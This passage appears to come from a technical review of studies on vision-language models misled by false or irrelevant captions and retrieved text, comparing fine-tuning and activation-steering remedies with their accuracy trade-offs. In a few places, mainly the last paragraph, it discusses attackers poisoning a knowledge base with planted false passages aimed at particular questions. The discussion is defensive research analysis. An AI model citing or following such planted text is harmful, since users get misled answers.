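In Sun and colleagues' tests, the untrained Qwen2.5-VL lost 17% of its score when given five unhelpful items, and the trained version lost 4%. The "accuracy degradation rate" of 42.45% they report for the untrained model is the sum of the points it lost with one, two, three, four and five unhelpful items. The helpfulness judgments seem to matter, since InternVL3's average over all six conditions, from no unhelpful items to five, dropped from 62.3 to 52.5 when the researchers left out the helpfulness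 score.

With a real search, training helped most when the search returned many items. Training raised Qwen2.5-VL's score from 40.0 to 47.2 with fifteen retrieved items, but lowered it from 37.6 to 33.9 with two.

Most of the unhelpful items, which the researchers call harmful, seem to be true. For a question about whether an Estonian kannel and an Irish bouzouki have the same number of strings, they include a picture of a violin and a passage about a musician's tour. The model learns to set aside irrelevant material like this. A planted passage that gave the bouzouki six strings would be relevant, so the trained model might well classify it as helpful and cite it. Training and testing both used WebQA, so the gains may not carry over to other collections.

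### Training on false and irrelevant captions

Deng and colleagues report that fine-tuning models on questions with altered descriptions reduced the models' bias toward text, even with limited data. Le and colleagues point out that this training tended to raise accuracy with every kind of text and with no text. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the models getting better at the questions in general. Such training can also make a model reject all text if it includes no text-only examples.

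Zhou and colleagues designed their training to avoid that outcome. They used 2,050 questions from MoGround-Base, where only the image or only the caption contains the answer. For the 1,252 image questions, they dropped the caption half the time and otherwise showed the true caption or a false one about equally often. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the false captions by picking the wrong option most easily confused with the right one and changing only the detail the question asked about, so these captions are effectively option-redirecting texts. For the caption questions, the model always saw both the image and the caption. These questions counted double, and a penalty kept the model's answers to them close to the original model's.

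The training produces a small set of changes to the model's attention weights, which the researchers then scale:

new weights = old weights + w · change

The value w = 0.5 was chosen on separate data. The flip rate (the share of correct answers that become wrong when an irrelevant caption is added) began to rise again above w = 0.75, and one model lost 10.3 points on standard tasks at w = 1.5. Answering takes no longer than before once the change is merged into the model.

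The next table compares this with three methods that need no training. Contrastive decoding runs the model with and without the image and shifts its less certain answers toward what the image contributes. The first three columns show the relative change in the flip rate, averaged over seven models, and the last shows the change in accuracy on four standard benchmarks.

| Method | MoGround-Base | Hand-written captions | Retrieved captions | Standard tasks (points) |
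|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line warning | +10% | +4% | −1% | +0.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +57% | +20% | +158% | −1.5 |
| Contrastive decoding | −27% | −19% | +1% | +0.3 |
| Weight change | −51% | −47% | −29% | −0.1 |

The weight change was the only method that worked on all three sets, two of which were not used in training. It also worked when the models wrote their own answers instead of choosing an option, though less well, with reductions of 39%, 24% and 11%. Results varied widely by model, and on the hand-written captions the flip rate fell by 67% in LLaVA-OneVision-7B but by only 4% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

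The 29% reduction is small in absolute terms. Retrieved captions had overturned only 2.6% of correct answers, so the reduction saves fewer than one correct answer in a hundred. Overall accuracy on that set, which also includes reading questions, rose by an average of 0.6 points across the seven models but fell slightly in four of them.

The weight change also made the models more likely to abandon correct answers to questions that only text can answer, which the 0.1-point loss on standard tasks does not include. Before the change, an irrelevant image overturned 3.0% of LLaVA-NeXT-8B's correct answers about exam passages. The change raised this rate by 2.4 points, while it lowered the rate for photographs with retrieved captions by only about 0.9 points. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the reduction for photographs was slightly larger than the increase for passages, at 0.6 points compared with 0.3.

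The most important gap is that Zhou and colleagues trained their models to resist false captions but measured only the effect of irrelevant ones. Because the method trains on false captions, it might also protect against text that steers a model toward a different answer option, but nobody has reported testing this.

### Steering with a fixed direction

Le and colleagues tested their steering method on option-redirecting text. The first of its two stages searches for directions in the model's activations that separate good behaviour from bad. A direction here is a list of numbers that one can add to or subtract from an activation.

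For each dataset, the researchers took 15 to 50 example questions that were not in the test, each with an option-redirecting text. They ran each example in pairs that differed in a single respect:

1. For the image direction, they ran the model once with the full image and once with some image tokens masked at random. They subtracted the first set of activations from the second and averaged the difference over the image tokens.
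2. For the text direction, they kept the prompt the same and followed it with either the right answer or the wrong answer that the text supported. They subtracted the activations for the wrong answer from those for the right one.
3. At each layer, they reduced each collection of differences to its first principal component, the direction along which the differences vary most.

This gives a direction v_image and a direction v_text for each layer. During the test, every activation h at that layer changes by the same amount:

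in the image encoder: h′ = h − a · v_image

in the language model: h′ = h + b · v_text

with a between 0.3 and 0.5 and b between 0.1 and 0.5. The idea is to move the model away from the state it is in when it sees poorly and toward the state it is in when it answers correctly.

Le and colleagues say that in the second step they measured the activations at the tokens of the auxiliary text. But those tokens come before the answer, so their activations can't depend on it and should be identical in the two runs. Presumably the measurement included the answer's own tokens. A principal component also has no built-in sign, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers decided which end was the correct one.

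Whatever the details, this stage did very little. On its own it raised accuracy with option-redirecting text by an average of 0.24 points.

Zhou and colleagues had a similar result with irrelevant captions. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, they found the direction that best separated questions where the caption had overturned the answer from questions where it hadn't. Removing it repaired 3.7% of the overturned answers, while removing a random direction repaired 4.7%. The two studies used different texts and different ways of finding a direction, so their agreement is some evidence that no single direction controls how far a model follows bad text. (Hua and colleagues did better with a fixed change of another sort, amplifying one attention head in Qwen2.5-VL, though only with one-line captions.)

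### Correcting each question separately

The second stage of Le and colleagues' method computes a new correction for every question from that question's own image. At each of the chosen layers, mostly in the middle and later part of the language model, it works as follows:

1. Average the activations of the question's tokens.
2. Compare this average with each image token by cosine similarity, and keep the K most similar. K is 7 for photographs and 20 for video frames.
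3. Average the activations of those image tokens, and subtract the activation of the last token of the auxiliary text:

d = average of the K image tokens − last text token

4. Add a fraction of the result to every token of the question and the auxiliary text:

h′ = h + β · d

In the cyclist example from the ladder, asking why he has stopped should select the image tokens around the bicycle. If the text describes a flat tyre but the photograph shows a loose chain, d points from the text's version toward the photograph's.

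Le and colleagues describe β as small, but they used values from 0.2 to 0.6. For the last text token itself, the formula works out to

h′ = (1 − β) · h + β · average of the K image tokens

At β = 0.5, that token ends up halfway between the text and the image, and the same thing happens at the next layer.

The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, over six models and four datasets.

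| Auxiliary text | Fixed direction only | Per-question correction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option-redirecting | +0.24 | +6.72 | +6.99 |
| Faithful | +0.11 | −1.50 | −1.30 |
| None, or one of the other three kinds | +0.06 | +0.07 | +0.16 |

Nearly all the benefit comes from the per-question correction. With both stages, accuracy with option-redirecting text rose from 54.6% to 61.6%, which recovers less than a third of the accuracy lost to the text. The largest gain was 14.6 points, for InternVL3.5-4B on ScienceQA, but the model still scored only 50.1%, compared with 88.6% without text. In all 24 combinations of model and dataset, the steered model with option-redirecting text did worse than the unsteered model with no text.

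Zhou and colleagues' tests help explain why a per-question correction works better, and why it has to be mild. Their most effective repair restores the model's internal state from the image-only run. It worked well when they applied it only to answers they already knew the caption had overturned. When they applied it to every question, accuracy on questions that only the caption could answer fell by 27 to 70 points, because the repair also erased the caption's information. When they used a trained detector to choose where to apply it, the repair removed only 2% to 22% of the distraction. Le and colleagues avoid needing a detector by applying a small correction to every question, so it also affects questions with good text.

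### Does the correction vanish when the text is true?

Le and colleagues say the correction leaves useful text alone, because faithful text agrees with the image and d is therefore close to zero.

The results don't support this. With both stages, accuracy with faithful text fell in 23 of the 24 combinations and stayed the same in the other. The researchers describe the losses as limited to a few combinations, but the combinations differ mainly in the size of the loss, which ranges from 0.2 to 3.5 points. The per-question correction must have caused the losses, since the fixed direction alone slightly raised accuracy with faithful text.

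There's also no strong reason to expect d to vanish. It is the difference between some image tokens and a text token, and Hua and colleagues' tests showed that the two kinds of token are quite different. A true sentence about a loose chain can therefore still have activations quite unlike those of the image tokens that show the chain. Le and colleagues plot the size of the correction at each layer, but they don't compare the sizes for faithful and misleading text. That comparison would test the claim directly.

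The near-zero changes with irrelevant and off-question text don't support the claim either, because such text hardly affected the models' accuracy, so a large correction to it could go unnoticed. Jung and Wang's remedy for recorruption had a similar drawback, since restoring attention to the image usually reduced the text's benefit.

### When steering pays

Steering gains 6.99 points when the text is option-redirecting and loses 1.30 when it is faithful. If a share p of the texts were option-redirecting and all the rest faithful, the average change would be

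6.99 · p − 1.30 · (1 − p)

Steering leaves average accuracy unchanged when p = 1.30 / (1.30 + 6.99), or about 16%, and lowers it when p is smaller. The other kinds of text make almost no difference, so even when they are included, steering raises average accuracy if there is more than about one option-redirecting text for every five faithful ones.

An operator could also leave the text out. In the ladder results, the three choices have these average accuracies:

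text without steering: 87.3 − 32.7 · p

text with steering: 86.0 − 24.4 · p

no text: 77.1

Steering is the best of the three only when p is between about 16% and 36%. Below that range, it is better to use the text without steering, and above it, to use no text. Ordinary search seems to fall well below this range. If 5.8% of texts supported a wrong option, as Zhou and colleagues' judge estimated for their retrieved captions, and the rest were faithful, steering would lower the score by about 0.8 points.

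The 16% break-even point is an average over quite different datasets. The same calculation gives about 6% for ScienceQA, 10% for A-OKVQA, 26% for VCR and 27% for the videos. The 16% figure may also be too low for text from a new source. Le and colleagues searched for the best settings separately for each model and dataset, and the paper doesn't mention using a separate set of questions for that search. The examples used to set the fixed direction also contained the same kind of misleading text as the test.

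They chose not to compare steering with fine-tuning, reasoning that a fine-tuned model might do better only because it had become more capable or had learned to distrust all text. This is a fair reason to keep the models unchanged when measuring how text affects them. It is a less convincing reason to skip the comparison when looking for a remedy, because tests with faithful text would show whether a fine-tuned model distrusted all text, just as they showed the drawback of steering.

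The average share of false text is also a poor guide to the risk from planted text. An attacker who poisons a knowledge base targets particular questions, and nearly every text retrieved for those may be false even if false entries are rare overall. Steering the model on every question to protect those few would lower accuracy on the rest. To steer it only on the targeted questions, a system would have to identify them, which Zhou and colleagues' detector did badly.
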